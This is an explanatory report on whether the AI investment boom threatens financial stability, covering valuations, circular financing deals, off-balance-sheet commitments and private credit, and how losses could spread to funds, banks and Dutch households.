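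The main difference from 2000 is that today's AI companies have earnings behind their shares. Many dot-com companies had no profits, and some had hardly any revenue. In an earlier report, the ECB described today's AI companies as highly profitable and did not think that a bubble had formed, although it found valuations questionable, according to Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident*. In January 2025, ECB economists had compared the two booms and noted that the earlier one had many highly leveraged firms. They also found that market value was significantly more concentrated in a few companies than even in the dot-com bubble.

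AI firms are still adding debt, according to the foreword to the ECB's latest review, so they differ from the indebted companies of 2000 less than they did. Concentration in a few rich companies makes bankruptcies much less likely than they would be among hundreds of start-ups, but it also means that bad news about any one company does more damage to the index.

Profits did not protect shareholders in 2000 either. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment the internet runs on, was large and profitable when its shares peaked in March of that year. They lost more than 80% of their value by late 2002 and did not regain the peak until December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak were right that the internet would transform the economy and that Cisco would make money from it, but they paid too much. The comparison with Nvidia is imperfect, because Cisco's shares traded at a far higher multiple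 of earnings in 2000 than Nvidia's have recently.

### Whether profits and productivity can justify the prices

People who think the prices are reasonable can point to results that almost nobody forecast. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 117%, according to EconoTimes's article on the October fall. Its net income grew from $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023, a weak year, to about $73 billion two years later. Higher profits therefore account for most of the 20-fold rise in its share price. In a pure bubble, the price would have risen far faster than earnings, but Nvidia's has not risen much faster.

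Sales to businesses and individuals who use AI are growing quickly too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Few companies have multiplied their sales by twelve in a year from a base of more than a billion dollars a quarter. Unlike a chip maker's revenue, which shows only that AI companies are spending, a developer's revenue shows that customers are willing to pay for the product.

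AI models are also improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for publicly available models on a new, harder set of tasks. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If AI can soon do work that takes people weeks, its developers could compete for a share of what employers now spend on salaries, a much larger market than software. Forecasts that look ambitious today might then prove too low. Even a small underestimate would matter, because raising expected growth from 5% to 6% in the pricing formula lifts the price by half.

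These are serious arguments, and AI companies do have real businesses. But high share prices depend on growth continuing for many years, and the same figures from Anthropic show it slowing. Revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Those rates imply increases of nearly $7 billion and about $5.5 billion, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but any forecast that assumed the second quarter's growth rate would continue is already wrong.

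High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after an operating profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year, so the company has to grow several times larger to pay for these commitments. Nvidia's sales also call for some caution because, as Vujčić wrote in his foreword to the ECB's review, circular financing makes the industry's underlying demand hard to gauge.

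METR's results are also weak evidence about profits. Its tasks are largely in software, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. More importantly, better models do not necessarily make their developers richer. If several companies can offer similar abilities, competition will lower prices and pass most of the benefit to customers, which is the ECB's worry about cheaper models. Fast progress may make this worse, because a developer has less time to earn back the cost of one model before a rival releases a better one.

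The IMF is concerned that investment, borrowing and hopes of profit could grow faster than actual productivity, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). Productivity is output per hour of work, and in the long run its growth is the main source of the extra income customers can spend on AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, called the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom.

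Furman's estimate implies that roughly half of the boost to the American economy comes from high share prices, which make shareholders feel richer and spend more. This part would disappear if prices fell, so it is not evidence that the prices are justified. The rest comes from spending on construction and equipment, which reflects what companies expect from AI rather than what AI has achieved. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026) reported that Georgieva had a similar dependence in mind on 6 November, when she said that central banks should allow for a possible slowdown led by AI.

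Productivity gains could still come despite the weak figures. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and official statistics are slow to reflect a new technology's effects. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that many customers believe AI is already worth paying for. But a delay is costly for shareholders even if the gains arrive. At a discount rate of 8%, a profit that comes five years late is worth about a third less today.

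Georgieva estimates that AI could add half a percentage point to world growth. If it did so every year for a decade, the world economy would be about 5% larger than otherwise, which at today's size of roughly $120 trillion means an extra $6 trillion a year. Anthropic's current sales are about 1% of that $6 trillion, so AI companies would have plenty of room to grow. But most of the extra money would go to workers, customers and the businesses that use AI. Shareholders in AI companies would receive only what those companies could charge, minus the cost of chips, electricity and interest.

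## How debt and circular financing add to the risk

An AI company has to pay interest on its loans and honour its contracts even if its sales disappoint. If it cannot, losses spread beyond its shareholders to its lenders, landlords and suppliers. AI companies' debts and contractual commitments have grown very fast since 2024, and much of this does not appear as debt in their accounts.

### From their own cash to bonds

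Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres from the profits of their other businesses, such as advertising and software. If a project failed, the loss fell on shareholders, not lenders. Their plans are now too large for those profits to cover. *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the ECB's blog by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), cites credit analysts who expect hyperscalers to need more than $1 trillion for investment by 2028, which is at the low end of the estimates. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that IMF staff found the companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is falling fast.

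The hyperscalers have made up the difference largely by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Their share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) rose from less than 1% at the end of 2024 to about 9.5% in January through July 2026, according to IMF figures that EconoTimes reported.

This is a share of new bonds, and the hyperscalers' share of all existing bonds is much smaller. In the euro market, for example, American technology giants now sell almost 10% of the new bonds from non-financial companies. But Duquerroy and colleagues found that they make up only slightly more than 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices, with about €40 billion outstanding. Older bonds stay in the indices for years, so new ones change the share slowly. If the hyperscalers keep selling at this rate, their share of the total will move towards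 10%.

The €40 billion is close to a tenth of all the bonds these companies have outstanding, so the total is roughly €400 billion. That is a manageable debt for some of the most profitable companies in the world, and investors are lending to Alphabet on terms they would not offer a company they expected to fail. Alphabet recently borrowed ¥577 billion ($3.6 billion) in Japan, and the largest part of the loan was five-year notes paying 2.4%, according to the Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX*.

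Investors have started to ask for higher returns on hyperscalers' bonds, though. The credit spread on a bond is the extra yearly return that investors want for lending to a company instead of a very safe borrower. Spreads on hyperscalers' euro bonds have widened as the companies announced more spending and borrowing, while spreads for other companies have stayed stable. Demand for the new bonds also weakened somewhat after mid-2026. Duquerroy and colleagues thought this was probably a return to normal, since investors who expect a long series of bond sales have no reason to accept a low return on the first ones. They were more concerned about the credit ratings, which may rely on assumptions about future revenue and debt that turn out to be wrong.

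*Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz et al., 2026), written for the ECB's November review, examines what the new bonds mean for investors. Hyperscalers borrow for longer than most companies, so their share of long-term euro bonds has risen quickly, and only a few companies account for it. In its summary of the study, the ECB said this ties euro credit spreads more closely to American share prices. Investors who bought corporate bonds to balance the risk of shares may therefore see both fall together.

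### Borrowing through a separate company

Some of the borrowing is less visible than hyperscalers' bonds, because other companies borrow to build data centres that the hyperscalers then use. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes these arrangements. A group of investors typically sets up a new company to build and own a data centre. They put in some of their own money, and the new company borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract to buy the computing capacity, sometimes with guarantees. The new company uses the hyperscaler's rent to pay the interest on its debt.

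The hyperscaler has replaced one large upfront cost with payments over many years, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by March 2026 such financing vehicles were becoming a standard way to raise money for chips and buildings.

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is one of the largest examples. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the joint venture behind it, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The venture's bonds carried an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. Interest on $27 billion of debt at that rate is about $1.8 billion a year.

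Meta announced in October 2025 that it would lease the whole site for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the site's residual value for the first 16 years of operation, so it may have to pay the venture if it leaves and the site has lost value. This limits how much Meta would save by leaving. The bondholders are relying on Meta even though it did not issue the bonds, so the Financial Times argued that investors should consider the $27 billion alongside the $55 billion of bonds that Meta sold in its own name over the past year. The total is $82 billion, about half as much again as Meta's own bonds.

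Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until the asset comes into use. A hyperscaler can therefore sign a lease for a data centre that is still being built without adding to its reported debt. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), by six ECB authors, estimates that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The eight were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic.

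The Federal Reserve published a similar count the day before, as Lichtenberg noted. It found more than $3 trillion at seven companies in leases that have not started, residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The two totals cover different companies and use different methods, so they do not contradict each other.

Neither total is equivalent to a debt of that size, because the companies will pay over many years and will receive computing capacity that they can use or sell. The ECB's total probably also counts some money more than once. If Anthropic promises to pay a cloud provider, and the provider promises to lease a data centre to serve Anthropic, the total includes both promises, even though the same customers' money could pay for both. The $4 trillion is better evidence of how much the companies depend on one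 another than of how much they could lose.

The ECB analysis compared the arrangements with the years before 2008, when banks also used separate vehicles to keep debts out of their accounts. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of such assets back onto its balance sheet. In the ECB's adverse scenario, AI earnings disappoint and the hyperscalers' accounts gradually show the full debt behind the boom, which makes their leverage and credit ratings look worse.

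Trouble would probably come more gradually than it did in 2007, and the companies would have more time to respond. Citigroup's vehicles had to renew much of their borrowing every few months, so they could collapse if lenders refused. Investors who hold a data centre's bonds generally cannot demand repayment before the agreed dates.

### Private credit and short-lived chips

Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly to companies, rather than through a bank or a public bond market. In January 2026, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* predicted that AI companies would have to move from using their own cash to borrowing, with private credit playing a rapidly growing part. It described the risks to financial stability as moderate at the time. That November, Lagarde told members of the European Parliament that private credit was becoming a significant source of debt for AI infrastructure.

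Such loans are harder for outsiders to assess than bonds, because they rarely trade and their terms are often secret. But Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in a paper for the ECB's annual forum that the new funding is safer than what paid for earlier booms. Much of it comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait decades for their money. A pension fund that owes pensions in 20 years is better suited to hold a 20-year data centre loan than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Apollo is a large private credit manager, so it benefits if people believe this. Still, the argument fits what happened in 2008, when the most dangerous debts were those that lenders could call in within days.

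Patient lenders, such as a pension fund that never has to sell a loan, prevent a run but still lose money if the borrower stops paying. The risk of default depends partly on whether the asset lasts as long as the debt, and Vaz Cruz and her colleagues pointed to a mismatch between long-term debts and AI equipment that loses its value quickly.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion over 20 years at 6.5% and spends $6 billion of it on chips that are out of date after five years. Equal yearly instalments would be about $908 million, mostly interest at first. After five years the company still owes about $8.5 billion, and it has to buy new chips with more debt or money from its sales. The loan works out well only if the first chips earned a great deal while they were new.

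Slok's argument is therefore stronger for buildings than for chips. Meta said that Hyperion's $27 billion was for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, so a long loan suits the project reasonably well. But the site is worth much less if nobody wants another large data centre in Louisiana.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, are more likely than the hyperscalers to get into difficulty because they have more debt and lower profits. According to Stan, IMF staff saw them as possible weak links. They may also suffer from problems unrelated to demand, such as the shortages of energy, chips and grid connections that Lagarde mentioned. A borrower that finishes its data centre but has to wait a year for electricity pays a year's interest with no revenue from customers to cover it.

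### A circular deal step by step

Some AI companies also get money from the businesses that sell to them. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind, which worked as follows:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, in return for a stake in the company.
2. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
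3. Microsoft supplies that capacity with Nvidia's chips, which it has to buy from Nvidia.

Some of the money that Nvidia invests can therefore come back to it as sales. Suppose Microsoft spends $12 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion on Nvidia chips (the companies did not announce this figure). Nvidia would pay out $10 billion and take in $12 billion. It would record the $10 billion as an asset rather than a cost, because it exchanged cash for an equally valuable stake, and the $12 billion as revenue, a good part of which is profit. An investor who values Nvidia at a multiple of its profits would then value it more highly, although Nvidia itself supplied some of the money spent on its chips.

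In the ECB's words, such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both the chip maker and the cloud provider. Part of the demand that these companies report comes from their own decisions to invest. The investors' profits can also rise when Anthropic's valuation goes up, because companies that own part of it record a gain. Lichtenberg reported the ECB's finding that Alphabet and Amazon, which both sell computing to Anthropic, include such gains in their "other income". If Anthropic did badly, both their sales and this income would suffer.

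The deal is still genuine, because Anthropic receives computing capacity and the three companies announced the terms publicly. The investors' $15 billion covers only half of the $30 billion, so Anthropic always had to raise at least the other half from customers or other investors. Its revenue has since grown enough to pay for the deal, which suggests that Nvidia and Microsoft judged the risk well. The same structure would be dangerous with a start-up that had few customers, because the suppliers' own money would then fund almost all of the reported demand.

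### The IMF's review of 14 deals

IMF staff examined 14 publicly disclosed deals of this type since 2023. According to Vamvakidis and Wu's summary, the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Hyperscalers were the leading investors, and most of the money went to financially weaker AI companies. A handful of these companies received most of the financing and made most of the promises.

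The AI companies' funding comes to $950 billion, or 68% of the $1.4 trillion in purchases they had promised to make. Even if they spent all of it on those purchases, they would still need $450 billion from sales or new funding. The real gap is larger because they also have to pay staff and interest.

The funding gap may also be larger because the companies that received the investment owe only about $320 billion of the debt, according to Stan. Other parties to the deals, perhaps the cloud providers or the vehicles that build their data centres, must owe the remaining $330 billion or so. If the AI companies have only the $300 billion of equity and $320 billion of debt, they have funding for 44% of their promises and need another $780 billion.

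The payments are spread over years. If the companies had five years to find $450 billion, they would need $90 billion a year between them. Anthropic alone has sales of about $68 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. The gap looks manageable if revenue keeps growing as it has, but very hard to close if growth stalls and investors stop providing new money. Those two things could easily happen together, because slow growth is the most likely reason for investors to lose interest.

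IMF staff described this as "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value at the same time as the investor is losing money elsewhere for the same reason. At a press briefing, Jason Wu called the problem a "triple whammy". He was most likely referring to the supplier's expected revenue, the value of its shares in the customer and the value of the customer's debt, which all fall together in the IMF's account.

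For example, a chip maker might pay $3 billion for half of a start-up that owes lenders $6 billion and has promised to buy $14 billion of chips. Investors value the business at $12 billion, so its shares are worth $6 billion after subtracting the debt. If the start-up's sales disappoint and the business falls in value to $5 billion, the shares become worthless and the lenders can recover at most 83% of their money. The start-up also cannot pay for most of the chips. The chip maker loses much of the $14 billion in expected sales, as an ordinary supplier would, but it also loses its $3 billion investment and part of any loans it made to the start-up.

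Georgieva's estimate of about $1 trillion, two-thirds of it debt, probably covers largely the same deals as the October total. This is an inference from how similar the totals are, but if it is right, adding them would count most of the deals twice. Three days before her interview in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* gave the IMF's figure as "just over" $1 trillion. That is slightly more than the October total, so the IMF may have added a recent deal or two.

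In April 2026, the IMF wrote that the impact of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently", but its warnings in October and November were stronger. The change reflects growth in the borrowing, and no large circular deal had collapsed in the meantime.

### Spending that companies have already promised

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, according to Fortune's report on its filing to go public. Such commitments are hard to reduce when sales fall, so they enlarge gains and losses much as a loan does.

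Suppose an AI company has sales of $150 billion a year, fixed contracts that cost $90 billion and other costs of $30 billion, which leaves a profit of $30 billion. If its costs stay the same, a 20% fall in sales, to $120 billion, eliminates the profit, and a 20% rise doubles it to $60 billion. A company that bought computing capacity only as it needed it would probably pay more per hour, but its bill would be much smaller in a bad year.

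If Anthropic had to pay the $895 billion in equal installments over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its sales would have to grow by about a third from their latest rate to cover that, before salaries or any other costs. Its sales grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. The actual payment schedule may be different, and some contracts may allow the company to delay, cancel or resell capacity.

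Anthropic also had good reasons to sign the contracts. Data centres take years to build, and a developer that waits until it is sure of demand may find that competitors have taken all the capacity. But Anthropic's suppliers are planning around those contracts, and some are borrowing to build what it ordered. If Anthropic ever needed to renegotiate, the suppliers would have less revenue to repay their lenders, so an AI company's problems can harm lenders who never lent to it.

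### When supplier finance is sound

Lending to customers is an old and often sensible practice. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit, and aircraft makers have long helped airlines pay for planes. The supplier often knows better than a bank what its product can earn and how to resell it. A customer with a good business but little cash can start earlier, and the supplier makes a sale it would otherwise have lost.

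Telephone equipment makers did the same in the dot-com boom, with worse results. In 1998, the American manufacturer Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company, to buy equipment and services from Lucent. Winstar did not find enough paying customers and went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost a customer that also owed it money.

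The main difference between the two cases is where the customer's money comes from. Most car buyers repay their loans out of wages that have nothing to do with General Motors, whereas Winstar could repay Lucent only if its own new business succeeded. A car lender also has many customers, who rarely all lose their jobs at once. If one stops paying, the lender can take the car and resell it for a reasonable price.

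AI deals are mixed by these standards. The leading developers have large and fast-growing sales to outside customers, which Winstar never had. Their biggest suppliers are very profitable and could absorb the failure of a single customer. But a handful of companies account for most of the promises in the IMF's review, and they depend on demand for the same product. Used AI chips would be easy to resell while computing is scarce, but if a developer failed because demand had fallen, many other owners would be trying to sell at the same time.

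Nvidia sells chips to the neocloud CoreWeave and owns some of its shares. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that until April 2032 Nvidia would also buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. The initial order was worth $6.3 billion. The promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow and buy more chips, and Nvidia can easily afford it. But Nvidia would have to pay the most when demand for AI computing was low, which is also when it would sell the fewest chips.

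## How losses could spread to funds, banks and households

A fall in AI share prices harms people who don't own the shares only if some of the owners then have to sell, withdraw money, stop lending or cut their spending. Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the ECB's November 2026 review that euro area exposures to AI and government debt are rising, and that vulnerabilities are more pronounced in some parts of the non-bank sector than in banks. He gave no total for what investors could lose. The published figures cover particular holders and countries, and several of the most useful are Dutch.

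### Forced selling by investors who borrowed

Suppose an investor buys €100 of AI shares with €50 of their own money and €50 of borrowed money. If the share price falls by 20%, the shares are worth €80, but the investor still owes €50. The investor's own €50 has shrunk to €30, a loss of 40%.

The debt was half the value of the shares before the fall and is now 62.5% of it. To bring it back to half, the investor, who has already lost €20, has to sell €20 of shares into a falling market and repay €20 of the loan. That leaves €60 of shares and €30 of debt.

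More leverage means more selling. If L is the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, and the price falls by a fraction x, the investor restores the old ratio by selling:

sales, as a fraction of the original holding = (L − 1) × x

In the example, L is 2, so a 20% fall leads to sales of 20%. The table shows what the same fall does to a €100 holding at other levels of borrowing.

| Investor's own money | Share of it lost | Sales needed to restore the old ratio |
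|---|---|---|
| €100 | 20% | None |
| €50 | 40% | €20 |
| €33 | 60% | €40 |
| €20 | 100% | All of the remaining €80 |

Lenders do not always insist on the old ratio. In an ordinary American margin account, a broker lends money against shares, and the investor's own money must be at least 25% of the shares' value. The investor in the example still has 37.5% after a 20% fall, and the broker would not demand cash until the price had fallen by a third. Hedge funds negotiate their own terms and often borrow more. Many also have internal risk limits that make them sell before a lender demands cash.

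The first sales can cause others. If they push the price down another 5%, the investor's remaining €60 of shares falls to €57, and the investor has to sell another €3 of shares to restore the ratio. In this example, the spiral soon dies out. It would keep growing if leveraged investors owned so much of the market that each round of selling lowered prices by more than the last.

In November 2025 the ECB warned of "pockets of high leverage among hedge funds", as Investment Executive reported. In its review a year later, the ECB described leverage in investment funds as rising. A few heavily indebted funds can do damage even if the typical fund borrows little, so average leverage is not very informative.

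Investors without debt can stop the chain by buying. Many pension funds aim to keep a fixed percentage of their money in shares. If share prices fall 20%, a fund with €40 of shares and €60 of bonds has only €32 of shares, or about 35% of its total, and has to buy €4.80 more to get back to 40%. That is 12% of its original shareholding, so such funds could absorb all the selling in the example if they owned about 1.7 times as many shares as the leveraged investors. But pension funds tend to rebalance over weeks or months, while a lender may want cash by the next day.

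### Withdrawals from funds that hold little cash

Most investment funds have little debt, but their investors can usually ask for their money back on any working day. A fund keeps some cash for this and invests the rest. If investors withdraw 8% of a €1 billion fund that holds 3% in cash, the fund can pay €30 million immediately and has to sell €50 million of assets to pay the rest.

Investors also have a reason to leave before others do. A fund normally pays them that day's price, and the cost of selling in a hurry falls on everyone who stays. Suppose a €100 million fund has 100 equal investors, and 20 of them withdraw €1 million each. If the fund sells at 5% below quoted prices, it has to sell assets quoted at about €21 million to raise the €20 million. The remaining 80 investors then have about €987,000 each, a loss of 1.3%, which is small but gives them a reason to leave early next time.

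The discount depends on what the fund owns. It can sell €20 million of Nvidia shares within minutes at almost no discount. Corporate bonds trade much less often, and private loans to data centres hardly trade at all. So a fund that needs cash quickly will often sell whatever is easiest to sell, which may be shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI.

In May 2026 the ECB found that non-banks had remained resilient after war broke out in the Middle East. It cautioned that renewed volatility could lead investors to withdraw from riskier funds and could trigger margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral from investors who have borrowed or hold derivatives. It also said that non-banks' concentrated holdings of highly valued American assets could expose euro area investors to losses from both asset prices and exchange rates. For example, if American shares fall by 20%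 and the dollar by 5%, a European fund without protection against currency moves loses 24% on those shares.

The simplest protection is for a fund to hold more cash. It can also pay departing investors a lower price, so that they bear the cost of the sales they cause, or require them to give notice. EU rules that authorities have been phasing in since April 2026 require most managers of funds that allow regular withdrawals to have at least two such tools ready. Many American private credit funds for individuals limit withdrawals to about 5% of the fund per quarter. A limit prevents a fire sale, but investors who cannot get their money out are unlikely to put more in. If the fund stops growing, it has less to lend to new data centres.

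### Index funds and very large share offerings

An index fund owns the shares in an index in proportion to their market value, so it does not have to sell when prices fall. If AI shares halve in value, they become a smaller part of both the index and the fund without any trades. Index funds therefore add to the selling only if their own investors withdraw money.

When investors withdraw money from a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the fund sells some of every share it holds. The Magnificent Seven make up about a third of the index, so to pay out €300 the fund sells about €100 of their shares and €200 of shares in the other companies, including food producers and electricity suppliers. In a study for the ECB, Siciliano (2024) cited evidence that index investing may make share prices move together more, which makes markets more volatile. Index investing may also increase concentration in the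 largest companies.

Index investing is less common in euro area stock markets than in American ones. But according to the same ECB study, euro area investors own so many American shares that they are more exposed to the effects of index investing in the US than at home. A Dutch saver with a world index fund has a large part of that money in a few American technology companies, perhaps without having thought about AI.

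Very large IPOs can affect index funds too. When an index provider adds a new company, funds that follow the index have to buy its shares, and they sell a little of their other holdings to pay for them. *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026) examined large IPOs and index funds together for the ECB's November review.

Estimates of how much such offerings could disturb the market differ widely. The private bank Quintet wrote in *Mega-IPOs* that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could together be worth $3 trillion to $4 trillion, and that their arrival might be the largest liquidity shock since the dot-com era. But Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs* put the total expected supply of new shares at about 1% of the value of the American stock market, below the long-term average.

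Both figures can be roughly right, because Quintet counted the value of whole companies and Portfolio Adviser counted only the shares for sale. The smaller figure is the better guide to the first weeks, because other investors only have to pay for the shares on sale and most large indices weight a company by the shares the public can trade. A company that sold 5% of its shares would enter such an index at about a twentieth of its full value.

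The larger number matters more when lock-ups expire. These agreements stop founders, employees and early investors from selling their shares for a period after the IPO, often about six months. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells 5% of its shares in its IPO, for $50 billion. If its existing owners later sold another 20% at the same price, buyers would need $200 billion, four times as much. Portfolio Adviser also considered the expiry of lock-ups a greater risk than the offerings. Companies can reduce this risk by letting insiders sell in stages.

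A small supply of shares can also make the price volatile, because a few large orders can move it. If the $1 trillion company's share price rose 40% soon after the IPO, its value would increase by $400 billion, even though only a twentieth of its shares could be traded.

### Banks' loans to AI companies and to non-banks

Banks can lose money on AI by lending to AI companies or to the funds and other investors that finance them. The ECB thinks the danger from lending directly to AI companies is small. Vujčić pointed to banks' low direct exposure to AI, ample liquidity, robust profits and capital well above the required minimum.

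In a stress test by DNB, the largest Dutch banks' average core capital ratio falls by about two percentage points to 15.7%, still well above the regulatory minimums, DutchNews reported. The ratio is a bank's own capital divided by its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. At 15.7%, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has €15.7 billion of capital. If it lent €2 billion to data centre owners and lost half, its ratio would fall by about one percentage point.

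DNB's *Stresstest bevestigt veerkracht kleine en middelgrote banken* (2026) reported a similar result for small and medium-sized Dutch banks, which as a group would keep enough capital in a severe economic shock. However, the test of the largest banks assumed an escalation of the war in the Middle East rather than a collapse in AI financing. It is good evidence that these banks can bear heavy losses on ordinary loans, but weaker evidence about what would happen if several large funds got into trouble in the same week.

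Loans to non-banks are harder to judge because a fund's investors take the first losses. Suppose a private credit fund has lent €10 billion to AI companies, using €6 billion from investors and €4 billion from banks. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose half their money and the banks lose nothing. But the fund still owes the banks €4 billion and its loans are now worth €7 billion, so its debt has risen from 40% to 57% of its assets. The banks may refuse to lend it more, and the fund may stop lending even to companies that have no connection with AI.

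The amounts seem modest in Europe so far. DNB's *Overzicht Financiële Stabiliteit* (2026) found that European banks lend only limited amounts to private credit funds. DNB's survey of the largest Dutch pension funds and insurers found that the insurers' private credit exposure had risen to just over €16 billion in 2025, about 8% of their investments. This includes loans to all kinds of businesses. If a tenth of it had gone to AI companies and half of that were lost, the insurers would lose €0.8 billion, or 0.4% of their investments. However, DNB noted that the quality of private loans and the connections between the firms involved are typically unclear.

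Banks have misjudged loans to a non-bank before. Archegos, an American firm that managed one man's fortune, used money from several banks to build huge positions in a few companies' shares. None of the banks could see how much Archegos owed the others. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. The case shows that hidden leverage can badly hurt individual banks without causing a general crisis.

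Funds also lend to banks and keep deposits with them. A fund that needs cash to pay its investors may withdraw it even from a bank that has made no bad loans. The ECB warned in November 2025 that growing links with non-banks could expose weaknesses in banks' funding when markets are under stress. In a joint report, the ECB and the ESRB called the links significant but concluded that they do not currently pose "acute" risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*.

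Losses stop spreading at the banks if they have enough capital to absorb them and enough cash to replace withdrawn funding. Banks have improved both over the past decade, as the ECB noted in May 2026. A sound bank that runs short of cash can also borrow from the central bank against good collateral. Most non-banks cannot, which is one reason the ECB worries more about them.

### Households that spend less

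Shareholders tend to spend less when their shares lose value. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that Americans change their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for every dollar they gain or lose in the stock market.

Dutch households had a record €241.9 billion of investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to DNB's *Beleggingen huishoudens groeien door naar € 240 miljard* (2026). If all these investments lost 20% of their value, households would be €48 billion poorer. If households then cut their spending at the American rate, they would spend about €1.5 billion less a year, or slightly more than 0.1% of Dutch GDP. An AI correction would probably have a smaller direct effect, because not every investment would fall by that much.

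Losses would reach households more slowly through pensions. Members generally cannot withdraw their savings before they retire, so a pension fund rarely has to sell in a hurry and can wait for prices to recover. But Dutch funds must move to a new system by January 2028, and many already have. The new system ties pensions more closely to investment returns, so a long fall in share prices would reach pensioners sooner. Funds can soften the effect by taking less risk for older members and drawing on reserves.

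The effect would be larger in the United States, where households own far more shares relative to their income. If Americans bought less, European exporters would lose sales even in countries where few people own shares. Most families depend more on wages than on share prices, so the fall in spending would be limited unless companies cut many jobs. Central banks could support spending by lowering interest rates, but the ECB noted in its review that major central banks have been raising rates in response to inflation, which makes quick and deep cuts less likely.

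### What DNB's €13.5 billion measures

Gore-Langton reported that DNB estimated Dutch "investment exposure" to the worldwide building of AI infrastructure at around €13.5 billion, but gave no breakdown by holder or type of asset. That is almost certainly too small to include all Dutch holdings of shares in AI companies. Dutch pension funds manage well over €1.5 trillion, and if 10% of that were in the S&P 500, they would own about €50 billion of shares in the Magnificent Seven alone.

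DNB is therefore probably counting a narrower group of assets, such as loans, bonds and fund investments that pay for data centres and equipment. If so, the figure leaves out most of what Dutch savers would lose in a share price correction. Business AM's *De Nederlandsche Bank waarschuwt voor groeiende risico’s van AI en cyberaanvallen* (2026) reported a separate warning from DNB that a crash in overvalued AI shares could also hit Dutch pension funds.

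The €13.5 billion is limited in that it is only slightly more than 1% of annual Dutch GDP, which suggests that Dutch investors could bear the loss. Gore-Langton compared it with the roughly $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI worldwide in 2026. That comparison makes the Dutch share look tiny, but it is less useful for judging whether Dutch investors could absorb the loss.

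DNB's concern about complex structures and leverage is still consistent with a low total exposure. A Dutch insurer might invest €50 million in a fund that takes the first 10% of losses on a set of data centre loans. If those loans lost 10% of their value, the insurer would lose its whole investment. But it could not lose more than €50 million, and a complete count of exposures would already include that amount.

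The more troubling links would not appear in a count of AI assets. A hedge fund might borrow heavily to buy both AI shares and European corporate bonds. If the shares fall, its lenders will want cash, and it may sell the bonds to raise it. A Dutch pension fund that owns the same bonds would then lose money too, even if it has never invested in AI. DNB can ask Dutch institutions what they own, but it has much less information about foreign hedge funds that own the same assets.

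### The Danish assessment of 1 December

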